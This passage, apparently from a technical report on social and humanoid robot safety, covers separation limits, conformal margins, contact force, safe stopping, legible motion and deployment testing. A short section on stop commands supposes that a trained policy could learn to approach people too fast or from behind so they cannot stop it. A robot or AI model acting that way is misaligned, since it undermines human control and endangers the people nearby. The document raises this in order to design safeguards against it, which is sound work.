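The calculation assumed that the person stands still. If they walk towards the robot at 1.3 m/s, their speed also counts against the limit. The robot would then have to back away at 0.55 m/s when they are 1.2 m apart, and at 1.15 m/s when they are 0.6 m apart. A robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s cannot do either, and a robot with a wall behind it cannot retreat. If the robot stands still, a person starting 1.2 m away crosses the 0.45 m line in 0.58 seconds.

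A robot among moving people cannot guarantee a minimum distance by itself. Retreating when someone approaches may also be the wrong response, since the person may be coming to shake hands. The robot can make the weaker guarantee that it never approaches anyone too fast and that its body and arms are still if someone walks into it.

The filter also depends on the robot's sensors. It does not slow the robot for a person the sensors miss. If the robot detects a person but overestimates the distance by 0.2 m, then at a true distance of 0.6 m the filter allows 0.35 m/s instead of 0.15 m/s. Subtracting the largest expected error from each distance reading accounts for such overestimates. To account for undetected people, the filter can treat every spot the robot cannot see as occupied. A robot with a clear view of only 1 m at a blind corner would then have to slow to 0.55 m/s.

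With α at 1, a robot moving at the highest permitted speed would reach the line in exactly one second from any distance if it did not slow down, so a robot that takes longer than that to sense, compute and brake can cross the line. If the person is also walking towards it at 1.3 m/s, a robot closing at 0.75 m/s from 1.2 m away has only 0.37 seconds. Social Humanoid's delay of about 0.31 seconds would use up most of that. Halving α doubles the time available when the person stands still, but makes every approach slower.

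Factory engineers allow for such delays with a formula for how far a hazard must be from the sensor that detects people:

$$S = K\,T + C$$

The minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard is *K* × *T* + *C*, where *K* is a fixed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, *T* is the total time the machine needs to stop, and *C* allows for how far a person can reach in before the sensor detects them. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell at Siemens. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, detected anyone who stepped in. The robot itself took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop and stand, and the paper gives a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, so *K* × *T* is about 1.76 m.

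The true worst case looks longer. The largest values they list for each stage add up to 1.27 seconds, because the radio link can be silent for up to 192 milliseconds before a watchdog timer orders a stop. The distance then becomes 2.04 m. If the robot is walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, its own movement could add as much as 0.64 m. Their cell measures 3 m by 1.5 m, so even 2.04 m is longer than its short side.

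### Margins around forecast movement

A robot can gain time by forecasting where people will walk, but it must allow for errors in the forecast. Conformal prediction uses past errors to estimate how large these may be. The engineer runs the forecaster on recorded walks that were not used to train it, measures how far off each forecast was, and picks a radius that covers 90% of the errors. With 100 recorded errors, the radius is the 91st smallest. As long as new walkers behave like the recorded ones, a circle of that radius around the forecast will contain the person at least 90% of the time.

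Walkers in a hospital may not behave like those in the recordings, so Yao and colleagues let the margin δ adapt while the robot moves. Each of their estimators follows the rule

$$\delta_t = \delta_{t-1} + \kappa\,(e_t - a)$$

where *e<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the person turned up outside the margin and 0 if not, *a* is the share of misses the designer accepts, and κ is a step size. With *a* at 0.1 and κ at 5 cm, a miss widens the margin by 4.5 cm and a hit narrows it by 0.5 cm. The margin settles where one forecast in ten misses. Yao and colleagues run several estimators with different step sizes for each person and favour those that have recently done best.

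They gave the margins to the policy as part of its observations, and also used them to set the size of the zones that count towards the cost. In simulation, the two uses had very different effects:

| Training method | Runs that ended in a collision | Time spent in people's future paths | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.33% | 10.62% | – |
| With margins in the observations | 5.92% | 8.81% | 4% longer |
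| With margins and a limit on intrusion | 2.93% | 2.72% | 36% longer |

Giving the policy the margins as input removed about a fifth of the collisions, and the cost limit removed half of the rest. The quality of the forecast mattered less. When Yao and colleagues replaced their neural forecaster with the assumption that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction, 3.73% of runs ended in a collision. The difference from the rate with the neural forecaster was within the spread between training runs.

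Even the best version hit someone in about one in 34 runs, because the margins influenced training but no filter checked the trained policy's actions. A filter could use the same margins. Adding a 0.3 m margin to a distance limit of 0.45 m lowers the highest closing speed allowed at 1.2 m from 0.75 to 0.45 m/s.

The 90% figure applies to each forecast separately, so if ten people's errors are independent, the chance that all ten are inside their circles is only 35%. An adaptive margin also takes time to adjust, and a passer-by may be gone before then.

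A circular margin around a walker wastes space at the sides, because walkers change speed more readily than they step sideways. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) therefore uses ellipses. People also respond to the robot, so prediction errors recorded around one policy may not apply to another. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses this problem.

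### Robots that freeze

A larger safety margin around people leaves the robot less room to move. For example, if a person walks down the middle of a hallway 3.2 m wide, and the person and the robot each have a radius of 0.3 m, their centres can be at most 1.3 m apart as they pass. The two radii take up 0.6 m of that, which leaves a gap of 0.7 m. If the required margin is larger than this, the robot can't pass and can only stop or back out.

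Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named the freezing robot problem in 2010. In a crowd, the regions where people are forecast to be grow and merge until they cover every path, and the planner stops the robot or makes it swerve pointlessly. Trautman and Krause proposed forecasting the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming that people make room. This gets the robot moving, but simulated robots trained under the same assumption learned to push.

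Caution of this kind does not necessarily prevent collisions. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, a robot steered by social forces ran out of time in 63% of runs and hit someone in 21%. Its paths were the longest of any method, so the forces seem to have driven it back and forth. The policy with the cost limit ran out of time in 0.13% of runs, which suggests that a robot that learns to plan for a larger distance can keep it without getting stuck.

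A robot that gets stuck needs a fallback behavior so that it doesn't block a doorway. It could move to the nearest wall, ask people to let it through, or call a member of staff after ten seconds.

How a robot slows down also matters for people's comfort. Jafari and colleagues compared two automatic controllers with a robot that a person drove by remote control. Pedestrians found the controller that took time to collision into account more comfortable than the other, though it was slower. They preferred the human driver to both, and their ratings suggest that smoothness was the reason. A barrier function, which reduces speed gradually, should therefore feel better than a rule that halts the robot abruptly at 0.45 m.

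### Force and pressure during contact

A robot has to drop its distance limit to shake hands, so it needs a force limit instead. An international specification for robots that work beside people allows a sustained force of up to 140 N on the chest, 110 N on the abdomen and 65 N on the face. The kick that hit the boy in Xinjiang was about 100 N, just under the abdomen limit, so limits meant for adult workers are a poor guide near children.

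Pressure needs its own limit, because the same force can be harmless or painful depending on the contact area. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 1 N/cm² when spread over 50 cm² of forearm, but 100 N/cm² when applied by a hard edge over 0.5 cm².

Most robots that touch people control force through compliance. In impedance control, the robot's hand behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

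$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x) + b\,(v_{\text{target}} - v)$$

Here *x* and *v* are the hand's position and speed, *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *b* is the strength of the damper. If a person holds the robot's hand 10 cm from its target, a soft spring of 200 N/m pulls with 20 N and a stiff one of 2,000 N/m pulls with 200 N. In a hug, the robot might aim its arms 5 cm inside the expected surface of the person's back, so that the soft spring presses with a gentle 10 N. If the surface is 10 cm farther out than expected, the soft spring presses with 30 N and the stiff one with 300 N.

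Admittance control does the reverse, measuring the force and calculating a movement from it. With a virtual damper of 50 N·s/m, a push of 20 N moves the robot's arm away at 0.4 m/s. This would suit the push-triggered release from a hug described earlier.

A humanoid also has to stay upright while it yields. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) describes controllers that rank balance and motor limits above interaction with the person. If the limit on contact force is one of the lower-ranked tasks, a robot that is losing its balance could press harder on the person to stay up. Other controllers combine all the tasks in a weighted sum, so safety can again be traded off against other tasks. The paper recommends making critical safety requirements hard constraints.

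Compliance cannot soften the first moment of an impact. In a simple model, an arm with effective mass *m* that hits a body of stiffness *c* at speed *v* produces a peak force of *v*√(*mc*). For a 3 kg arm and a chest stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, this is 274 N at 1 m/s and 82 N at 0.3 m/s. The peak comes after about 17 milliseconds, before a policy that acts 50 times a second acts again, so the robot has to slow its arm before contact.

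Learned policies do not touch people gently unless they are trained to. REACT's main contact reward, for example, sets a minimum force but no maximum. In the patient-lifting study, Miller and colleagues pushed the simulated person at random with forces of 300 to 500 N to imitate spasms and other sudden movements, and the policy learned to grip more tightly as a result. This helps during a spasm, but the robot might grip just as tightly when a patient is struggling to get free.

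The physical robot in that study lifted only a 15 kg mannequin. It replayed movements recorded in simulation without reacting to what happened, and some attempts failed. Miller and colleagues want the robot to have touch sensors over its whole body and, as a further safeguard, control that limits force before it lifts people.

### Stopping a humanoid safely

Every limit described so far relies on the robot being able to stop. Cutting the power stops a factory arm, but it makes a walking humanoid fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A humanoid has to keep its motors and balancing software running to stand still. Ding and colleagues call this difference between the arm and the humanoid the fail-passive gap.

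Stopping harder does not always help either, because an abrupt halt can tip the robot over, and a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stop. Ding and colleagues cut the radio link to their humanoid in four ways, three times each, and it came to a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are encouraging but consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. The conventional emergency stop they use as a reference has about one dangerous failure in 136 million hours. They have no such figure for the humanoid because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails.

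Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, used reinforcement learning to train the same model of robot to stop. In simulation, it stopped without falling from 96.4% of 179,650 starting poses and speeds taken from human motion recordings. The success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the robot's limit for recovering was around 2 to 3 m/s.

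Two further networks estimate whether a stop will work. If either predicts failure, the motors only damp the movement, and the robot sinks to the ground. The networks wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If both figures refer to the same test, the networks approved only about 113,000 of the 173,000 stops that would have worked, and the robot would have gone down unnecessarily in the other third. That may be acceptable in an empty warehouse, but beside a child the fall could be more dangerous than attempting the stop, and the networks receive no information about who is nearby.

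A monitor can also stop the robot before anyone presses the button. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that constantly predicts whether the robot could still stop safely, so that it can stop while it is able to. On recordings from a real humanoid, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but raised a false alarm in 30% of safe ones. The designer can catch more unsafe states by accepting more false alarms. In simulation, the network caught 99.4% of unsafe states and misjudged 38% of safe ones with a strict threshold, compared with 81.5% and about 1% with a lenient one.

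Most of the unsafe moments occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down an object. Its stopping routine moves the arms into a fixed pose, and they could hit something on the way. The routine could also be harmful during a hug. When the floor had more friction than in training, the monitor recognised 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%.

Sun and colleagues argue that detecting over 99% of unsafe states satisfies a recognised industrial safety level. A later paper by Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier one, takes the more cautious view that a monitor learned from data cannot by itself support certification. The later view is easier to defend, because the 99% figure comes from simulation and results on the real robot were worse.

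### A humanoid that kneels

Digit 5, a humanoid robot unveiled by the American company Agility Robotics in September 2026, stops or sits down when it detects people nearby. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and widens its base, so it should depend less on active balancing than when standing. It also has less far to fall.

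Earlier Digit robots already had a stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. They still had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. However, hours behind a barrier provide little evidence of safety beside people. The article also warns that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier than similar machines on wheels.

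Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a hand-held device that lets a supervisor stop one of Agility's robots, and external systems that make the robot aware of things its own sensors cannot detect. These could help protect people hidden round a corner, whom a filter on the robot would miss.

Kneeling for everyone would be impractical in a lobby. If 200 people an hour came near and the robot took 15 seconds to kneel and rise for each, it would spend 50 minutes of every hour doing so. Digit 5 can also step aside or stand still while someone passes, depending on the kind of human presence it detects. A robot that greets people would need a similar range of responses. It should kneel only when someone appears too close for it to stop in time and it can get down without hitting them.

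## Making learned behaviour predictable to people

A robot can obey all of these limits and still be involved in an accident, because people also avoid the robot by guessing where it will be a second or two later. In 2023, a delivery robot crossed in front of a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to the police, she waited for it to pass and walked behind it, and it then reversed into her and knocked her down. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* quotes the police report's description of the robot "abruptly changing direction". FOX 10 Phoenix (2026) reports that she is suing the manufacturer. It is not clear whether the robot had learned to drive this way, but it was reasonable for her to expect it to keep going, since a robot that has just driven past usually does.

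Surprise can also make people move without meaning to. In *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021), 29 people did a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm repeatedly approached to within 25 cm of it. Two observers checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as jerking shoulders or freezing, and found by far the most on the first approach, which none of the participants expected. A jerk like this could put a hand in the robot's way, or unbalance someone who is standing, even if the arm moves too slowly to injure anyone by itself.

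Kirschner and colleagues used the later approaches to calculate a speed limit intended to keep such reactions below 15%. It allows 0.41 m/s at 25 cm from the tablet and 0.18 m/s at 10 cm. In a test with 11 new participants, the limit worked at 10 cm and beyond. At the edge of the tablet, about 4 cm from people's fingertips, between 25% and 50% of approaches still caused a reaction, although the arm was moving at only 0.03 m/s. The calculation also left out each person's first approach, and most approaches in a lobby are somebody's first.

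### Predictable and legible motion

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. A nurse who has just sent the robot to the lift needs predictable motion, while a visitor who has never seen it needs legible motion.

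Both properties depend on a cost *C*, such as path length, that the observer expects the robot to keep low. The most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. To model legibility, suppose the observer has watched the robot move from its start *S* to a point *Q* along a path ξ. The probability they give to each possible goal *G* is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

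where *V<sub>G</sub>* is the lowest possible cost of reaching *G* from a given point, and *P*(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. A goal becomes more probable if the path so far would be an efficient way to reach it. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability given to the true goal *G*\*, with early moments counting more:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

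Here *T* is the duration of the movement, and *f*(*t*) is a weight that falls with time, such as *T* − *t*.

### A detour that reveals the goal

Suppose a robot is heading for a lift 8 m straight ahead. A visitor stands 5 m ahead and 1 m to the right of its path, and cannot tell whether the robot is coming to them. Both goals seem equally likely at first, and the model adds a penalty of 5 for each metre of path. The distance already travelled is the same for both goals and cancels out, so only the robot's progress towards each goal matters. After 2 m, the robot is 2 m closer to the lift and 1.94 m closer to the visitor, so the model gives the lift a probability of only 58%.

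The robot could instead drive first to a point 2 m ahead and 1 m to the left, then straight to the lift. This path is 8.32 m long, or 4% longer.

| Distance the robot has advanced | Probability of the lift, straight path | Probability of the lift, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 53% | 68% |
| 2 m | 58% | 89% |
| 3 m | 66% | 94% |
| 4 m | 83% | 98% |

With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four rows, the legibility is 0.60 for the straight path and 0.83 for the detour. The detour also passes the visitor at 1.5 m instead of 1 m. The cost of 5 per metre is an assumption about how efficient people expect the robot to be. At a cost of 1 per metre, the probabilities after 2 m would be 52% and 60%, so the visitor would still be unsure.

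A second visitor 1 m to the left of the straight path would change the result, because the detour heads towards them. After 2 m of the detour, the model gives this visitor a probability of 69% and the lift only 28%, compared with 41% for the lift on the straight path. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise found that the direct path is the most legible one to a goal that lies between two others. *Legibot* (2024), a planner for service robots that deliver items, therefore treats everyone nearby as both an observer and a possible goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) also plans motion for several observers.

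### How much exaggeration helps

To test legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa showed people videos of a hand reaching for one of two objects and asked them to stop the video when they knew which. People tended to identify the object sooner when the hand curved away from the other one, although the effect was small. In a second experiment, with 297 people and a simulated dot that moved towards one of two goals, legibility rose as the curve grew, but only up to a moderate size. In a follow-up, people who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The researchers therefore limited the path's cost.

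Finding out what people expect is harder. People did not find a direct reach by HERB, a robot with two arms, more predictable than a curved one. The researchers asked five people how they thought HERB would move and got five different answers. One thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found that people collaborated more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved predictably. Motion planned only to get the task done could harm coordination.

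### Training a policy to be readable

A designer could subtract the observer's remaining doubt, which is one minus their probability for the true goal, from the reward at every step. If that probability is 0.9 throughout, a trip of 20 steps loses 2 points and a trip of 30 steps loses 3, so the shorter trip scores higher. Adding the probability to the reward instead would give the shorter trip 18 points and the longer one 27. The robot would then be rewarded for taking longer, as it was in the museum guide example.

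Making a robot predictable requires a model of what people expect. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose building one from demonstrations of how people would move or want the robot to move, then lowering the probability of motions that made people intervene. Their score is the average log-probability per step of the robot's motion under this model. The average can hide a dangerous moment, since a robot that scores −1 on 99 steps and −10 on one sudden lunge averages −1.09, which is better than a slightly odd robot that scores −1.2 on every step. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, so a team should report the worst step as well as the average.

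Predictability also depends on how the robot chooses actions from its policy. If the policy gives a 51% probability to passing on the left and 49% to passing on the right, a robot that picks at random at every step will change sides unpredictably. Always taking the more likely side helps, but a small sensor error can still reverse the choice. The robot could commit to a side and change only if the policy strongly favours the other, say with a probability above 70%, or if a safety filter requires it.

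### Two controllers and a human driver

The best evidence here on how people react to different styles of driving comes from robots whose behaviour was not learned. Jafari and colleagues had 32 volunteers walk towards a wheeled robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide. Each volunteer met the robot five times under each of two automatic controllers. Half the volunteers also met it under remote control at 1.4 m/s, and the other half at 2.8 m/s. The operators could steer but not change the speed. The volunteers believed every run was automatic.

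Both controllers use the social force model described earlier. In one, the push away from people depends mainly on distance, and for someone straight ahead it grows from 15 newtons at 4 m to 74 newtons at 1 m. In the other, it depends on the projected time to collision and grows from 5 newtons at two seconds to 148 newtons at one second. The researchers tuned a few constants in simulation, but the rules are fixed formulas. The first four rows of the table are average ratings out of 5.

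| | Time-based controller | Distance-based controller | Remote control, 1.4 m/s | Remote control, 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 3.52 | 2.97 | 4.04 | 3.54 |
| Smoothness | 3.51 | 3.92 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Distance kept | 3.66 | 2.86 | 3.81 | 3.55 |
| Speed | 3.80 | 3.19 | 4.28 | 3.17 |
| Average speed near the person | 0.72 m/s | 1.85 m/s | 1.42 m/s | 2.85 m/s |
| Closest distance | 0.99 m | 0.73 m | 0.95 m | 1.02 m |

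People found the robot with the time-based controller less comfortable than the slower remote-controlled robot, although it drove at half the speed and kept about the same distance. They found it no more comfortable than the faster remote-controlled robot, which drove past at four times its speed. Jafari and colleagues suggest that smoothness is the likely reason, since people rated both remote-controlled versions as smoother.

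Smoothness cannot be the only factor in comfort, because people found the time-based controller more comfortable than the distance-based one but less smooth. The remote-controlled robot also moved at a constant speed, so a walker had to predict only its steering. But in one recorded run, the time-based controller slowed the robot from 2.5 to about 0.2 m/s before it turned, so the walker had little idea which side it would take. The experiment did not separate the effect of constant speed from that of the human driver's skill. Running the automatic controllers with a limit on acceleration would help separate them.

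In another recorded run, the robot and the walker each mispredicted what the other would do. The distance-based controller detected the walker at 5.9 seconds but did not turn until about 7 seconds. The walker, who had seen no reaction, moved to the same side at about the same time, and the robot had to brake before they could pass. An early turn, like the detour to the lift, would have shown the walker which side to take.

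Jafari and colleagues also compared their results with published figures for other methods. Their two controllers passed the person without a collision in all 320 runs. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning had succeeded in 91% of runs and came within 0.59 m of people on average. But the learned policy's 91% comes from simulation, the speeds were different, and no one in the hallway rated a learned policy. The comparison shows that a simple formula can get a robot past one person reliably, but not that people would find a learned policy less comfortable or harder to predict.

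### Adaptation and consistency

A fixed formula gives people time to learn how the robot moves. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa asked 25 people to pick out the robot HERB's actual movement from three videos. They were right 62% of the time before watching 13 examples of how it moved, and 77% afterwards. When HERB moved in a less natural style, it was still not highly predictable after more than twice as many examples. A nurse who sees a robot move three times a week would need about a month to see 13 movements, so a policy that changed every week could change before the nurse had learned it.

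Familiarity with a robot can also be risky. After seeing the examples, many people stood closer to HERB than was safe. If an update then changed how the robot's arm moved, the people most familiar with it could be the most likely to get hit.

People also learn what a robot's odd movements mean. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a guide robot over repeated sessions. Some learned that when it backed up or pivoted, it was looking for a path, not stuck. Retraining the robot could remove those movements or change their meaning.

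Several studies have found that people prefer robots that behave consistently. In *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), participants had to keep a small robot from rolling off a table. They preferred a version with stable reactions to one that adapted quickly, which was too unpredictable. *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (2024) reports that people rated an adaptive voice assistant below a fixed one, apparently because the adaptive one seemed inconsistent.

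Other results favour adaptation. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people increasingly chose a robot that predicted their goal and adjusted its actions to suit. Five people expected five different movements from HERB, so no single style of movement can be predictable to everyone. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), one user found the fixed robot more predictable because its speed and path never changed, while another found the adaptive robot more predictable.

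These findings conflict less if what matters is whether people can see why the robot's behaviour changes. Someone working towards a goal can see that the robot is responding to that goal. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, where a person chooses the settings, from adaptation, where the robot responds to its surroundings, for example by lowering its voice in a noisy room. Both can be easy to follow, but a robot that treats people differently because of their past behaviour is harder to understand, especially for bystanders. A visitor who has watched it stop 1.6 m from three other people will expect the same, and may be startled if it has learned from a personalised reward to come within 0.8 m. A designer could personalise what the robot says and keep its movements the same for everyone, unless a person asks for more or less room.

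### Signals and fixed routines

A robot can use a light, a spoken phrase or a turn of its head to show what it is about to do. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a robot's movement should convey most of its intentions, with signals to clarify the rest. They propose that these signals mean the same thing on every robot, as traffic lights do on every road, but say that designers still need to test them with the people who will see them.

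Learned policies make signals harder to get right, because a policy that chooses a new action ten times a second may have no plan to signal. The robot would first have to commit to an action, for example by lighting its left side and waiting a second before it turns left. The signal should also match the command the motors receive after any safety filter has changed it. Otherwise the light could show a left turn while the robot stops. For the parking attendant, a warning sound and a pause before reversing might have been enough.

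A fixed approach routine limits what people have to learn. The robot could always stop 2 m away, turn to face the person, ask whether it may come closer, and wait three seconds. The policy would decide whether to start the routine but could not skip a step or speed it up. The routine suits newcomers, whom Kirschner and colleagues' speed limit does not cover. However, the robot loses some flexibility, and people may get bored. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one user understood the exercises better as the sessions went on, while another felt more prepared but reflected less because the interactions had become predictable. Varying the conversation while keeping the movements fixed would avoid most of this problem.

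### Updates that people can follow

If the team installs each new policy as a numbered version, staff can learn when the robot's behaviour has changed and how. The study of voice assistants suggests introducing adaptive features a few at a time, which may be less jarring. Short demonstrations would help regular users, and should cover what the robot can no longer do.

The team can also limit how much each version changes. It could run the old and new policies on the same recorded encounters and reject the new one if more than 5% of its social decisions differ. If each version changes a random 5% of decisions, about 40% could have changed after ten versions, so the team should also compare the new policy with the version that people were last shown. Distances need their own limit, since a robot that stops 5 cm closer with each version will be half a metre closer after ten. PPO's limit on each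 training update is not enough, because one new version can contain thousands of updates.

Urgent safety fixes should be exempt from any limit on how much a robot's behaviour can change at once. If a robot has been passing too close to people, one large, clearly announced change is better than ten small ones.

### A stop command that always works

When a prediction of the robot's behaviour fails, people need a way to stop the robot that does not depend on understanding it. The command should work for anyone nearby, including people who have never met the robot, and should bypass the learned policy. A spoken "stop", a raised palm and a button cover different people and situations. If the robot misses 5% of spoken commands and 10% of raised palms, and the errors are independent, it will miss 0.5% of people who use both. A loud crowd could make both fail at once by drowning out speech and blocking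 the camera, so the button is still necessary.

The robot should always respond by stopping its approach and holding still until the person moves away or invites it to continue. During a hug, it should let go first. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that fallback behaviour in general be simple and recognisable. The robot must also respond quickly, because it keeps moving until it recognises the command.

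Training can weaken a stop command even if the policy cannot override it. If a stop ends the encounter and the robot loses the reward for a handshake, it could learn to approach too fast for people to object, or from behind, where they cannot see it. The fixed pause at 2 m guards against this because the policy cannot shorten it. The team should also track how often people use the command. Less frequent use could mean that people are more comfortable or that the robot has become harder to stop, so staff should regularly test the command themselves.

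## Testing a robot and deciding whether to deploy it

Staff can check a stop command in an afternoon, but a dangerous mistake that happens once in 10,000 encounters takes far longer to find. A robot with 200 encounters a day would make it about once every 50 days. Before testing starts, the team has to decide how much evidence it needs, how to collect it without hurting anyone, and which results would make the team stop testing.

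### Four stages of testing

In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues advise researchers to filter out bad policies in simulation and to survey people only once the robot is reliable. They also describe several kinds of study with real people, from laboratory experiments to field studies in malls and on campuses. The stages below adapt their advice to a robot that not only drives past people but also greets and touches them. The reasons to stop are suggestions.

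| Stage | What it can reveal | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | collisions, pushing through crowds, failures when a sensor cuts out | the robot hits someone it had room to avoid |
| Laboratory | contact forces, responses to scripted refusals, first impressions | a contact above the force limit, or an ignored refusal |
| Supervised public trial | reactions of children, groups and people who tease the robot | an injury, or more interventions than the team planned for |
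| Monitored deployment | rare harm, wear, changes in people's habits | an injury, or a rise in near misses |

Simulation is a fast way to test a robot in many encounters. At ten seconds each, 30,000 encounters take 83 hours, or less than an hour if 100 copies run at once. They can include events too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a toddler running out from behind a pillar. But a test without failures shows only that the robot is safe around the simulated people, so some of them should be programmed never to give way to it.

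In the laboratory, volunteers can refuse the robot by saying no, raising a palm, turning away or pulling out of a hug. If the robot respects 59 refusals out of 59, the team can be 95% confident that it respects at least 95% of refusals like those. To be equally confident that it respects at least 99%, the team needs 299 respected refusals in a row. To test risky movements near children, the team should use a child-sized dummy.

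The volunteers should be new to the robot. Researchers told Francis and colleagues about several robots that had a good safety record around their developers but later hit visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way.

A public trial needs a supervisor who can stop the robot at any moment, but when the supervisor intervenes, the team can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If the robot touches nobody in 500 encounters but the supervisor steps in six times, the result reflects the safety of the robot and supervisor together. The team can replay the six cases in simulation without the intervention. Until then, it should count them as harmful contacts.

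### What to measure

Francis and colleagues set out eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, following social norms, understanding others, taking the initiative, and suiting the context. They treat the first seven as goals and use the context to decide how much each one matters. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering the mail.

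Weights help researchers compare methods, but a weighted total is a poor basis for deployment because good manners could make up for injuries. A team should instead set a separate limit for each measure. Francis and colleagues suggest 19 that software can calculate from the robot's movements, including collisions, jerkiness and the shortest time to collision. Since the list is for navigation, none of the 19 records whether someone refused the robot. For a robot that greets people, six measures would cover most of what matters:

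- **Contacts:** every touch the person did not invite, with its force, counting failed runs as well as successful ones.
- **Intrusions:** how often, how far and for how long the robot came inside the agreed distance uninvited.
- **Withdrawals:** how often people stepped back, changed their path or broke off after the robot acted.
- **Refusals respected:** the share of clear refusals after which the robot stopped and did not try again.
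- **Ratings:** the answers of a random sample of people who met the robot, including those who walked away.
- **Worst-served group:** the other five results for whichever group of people fared worst.

Testers have to measure how often the robot ignores a refusal as a share of refusals, not of all encounters. If 40 people in 1,000 encounters refuse the robot and it ignores ten of them, it has ignored 25% of refusals, but measuring by encounters would give a rate of only 1%.

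People also walk around a robot that is switched off, so the team needs a baseline to tell how many withdraw because of what the robot does. To get one, the team could leave the robot standing still in the same place for a few days and count how many people change their path.

Francis and colleagues recommend collecting ratings with short questionnaires whose answer choices are worded to fit each question. They also report that staff who looked after robots every day forgave the most errors, robot researchers forgave fewer, and newcomers forgave the fewest. The people running a trial are therefore likely to judge the robot too leniently.

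### How averages hide rare harm

When deciding whether to deploy a robot, its closest few encounters with people matter more than its average passing distance. Suppose one robot passes each of 100 people at 0.80 m, while another passes 98 people at 0.85 m and runs into the other two. The second robot has the larger average distance, 0.83 m. Because an average can hide collisions in this way, Francis and colleagues ask researchers to publish histograms or other details of the spread.

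Like average satisfaction, an overall rate of harm can hide a danger to one group. Suppose that 2% of a robot's encounters are with children and the rest are with adults, and that it harms a child in 1 of every 500 encounters and an adult in 1 of every 100,000. The overall rate is about 1 in 20,000. A team that accepts any rate below 1 in 10,000 would approve this robot, although a child's risk in each encounter is 200 times an adult's.

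Reporting results for the worst-served group reveals this problem but can also raise false alarms. If 10% of the people in every group dislike the robot and a team surveys 20 people from each of ten groups, there is about a 36% chance that at least one group's survey will show 25% or more disliking it. The team should survey more people from the group that did worst before concluding that the robot treats them badly. If the possible harm is serious, the team should pause the behaviour in the meantime.

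### How many clean encounters are enough

If the robot harms someone in a share *p* of encounters, the chance of *n* encounters without harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Encounters without harm | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Time at 200 encounters a day |
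|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95%, or 1 in 34 | half a day |
| 1,000 | 0.30%, or about 1 in 330 | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300 | 50 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |

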